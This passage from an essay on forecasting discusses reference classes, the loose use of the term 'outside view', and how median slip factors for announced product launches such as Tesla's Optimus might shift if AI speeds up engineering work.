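Product launches are much more like homework than the origin of life, because companies have announced thousands of dated products and the delays often have familiar causes, such as manufacturing trouble or poor reliability. The forecast still depends on the choice of reference class, as the table for Optimus shows. To reduce this problem, a forecaster can write down several classes before looking up their hit rates, then report the range. There may be no useful class for a claim that AI will surpass all of humanity by 2031. Flyvbjerg also concedes that good classes are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases can't predict an outcome more extreme than any of them.

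People also use the phrase "outside view" for methods that don't involve reference classes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* lists analogies, trends, deference to experts and a feeling that something sounds too strange to be true. Its author, Daniel Kokotajlo, guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a real reference class, and recommends naming the actual method. In one of his examples, a forecaster doubles a timeline because things generally take longer than people expect, but admits that data would be better. Kokotajlo calls this bias correction. The median slip factor of 2 used for Optimus is open to the same criticism. It roughly matches many known delays, but it remains a guess until somebody collects the slip factors for a complete set of announcements.

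### Does fast AI progress make old base rates useless?

Some recent AI forecasts were too cautious, especially those about mathematics and coding, and a base rate from the 1990s would not have helped. When progress is fast and a good measure of it exists, such as METR's time horizon, extending the trend works better than counting how often old predictions came true.

Launch dates are different because the slip factor compares a project with its maker's own plan. If AI makes engineers twice as fast and the company already expects this, it will announce an earlier date and can miss that date by the same proportion. Progress reduces the slip factor only if the company didn't expect it. The makers of AI presumably know more about coming models than their customers do, but Amazon and Apple still took far longer than announced to finish their assistants.

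Unexpectedly good AI could still raise the chance of delivering on time. Suppose Tesla's deliveries would take 28 months at the pace expected now, a slip factor of 2. If AI then doubles the speed of half the work but not of the rest, which is mostly hardware, the total falls to 21 months and the slip factor to 1.5. With 1.5 as the median, the chance of being on time rises from 16% to 28%.

When progress speeds up, a forecaster should give recent cases more weight and widen the distribution, but keep the old cases. A forecaster who thinks the old cases no longer apply can test this by recording this year's announcements and calculating their slip factors as the products arrive. If the median slip factor for robots and agents drops to 1.2, the old parameters were wrong, and the next forecast should use the new ones.
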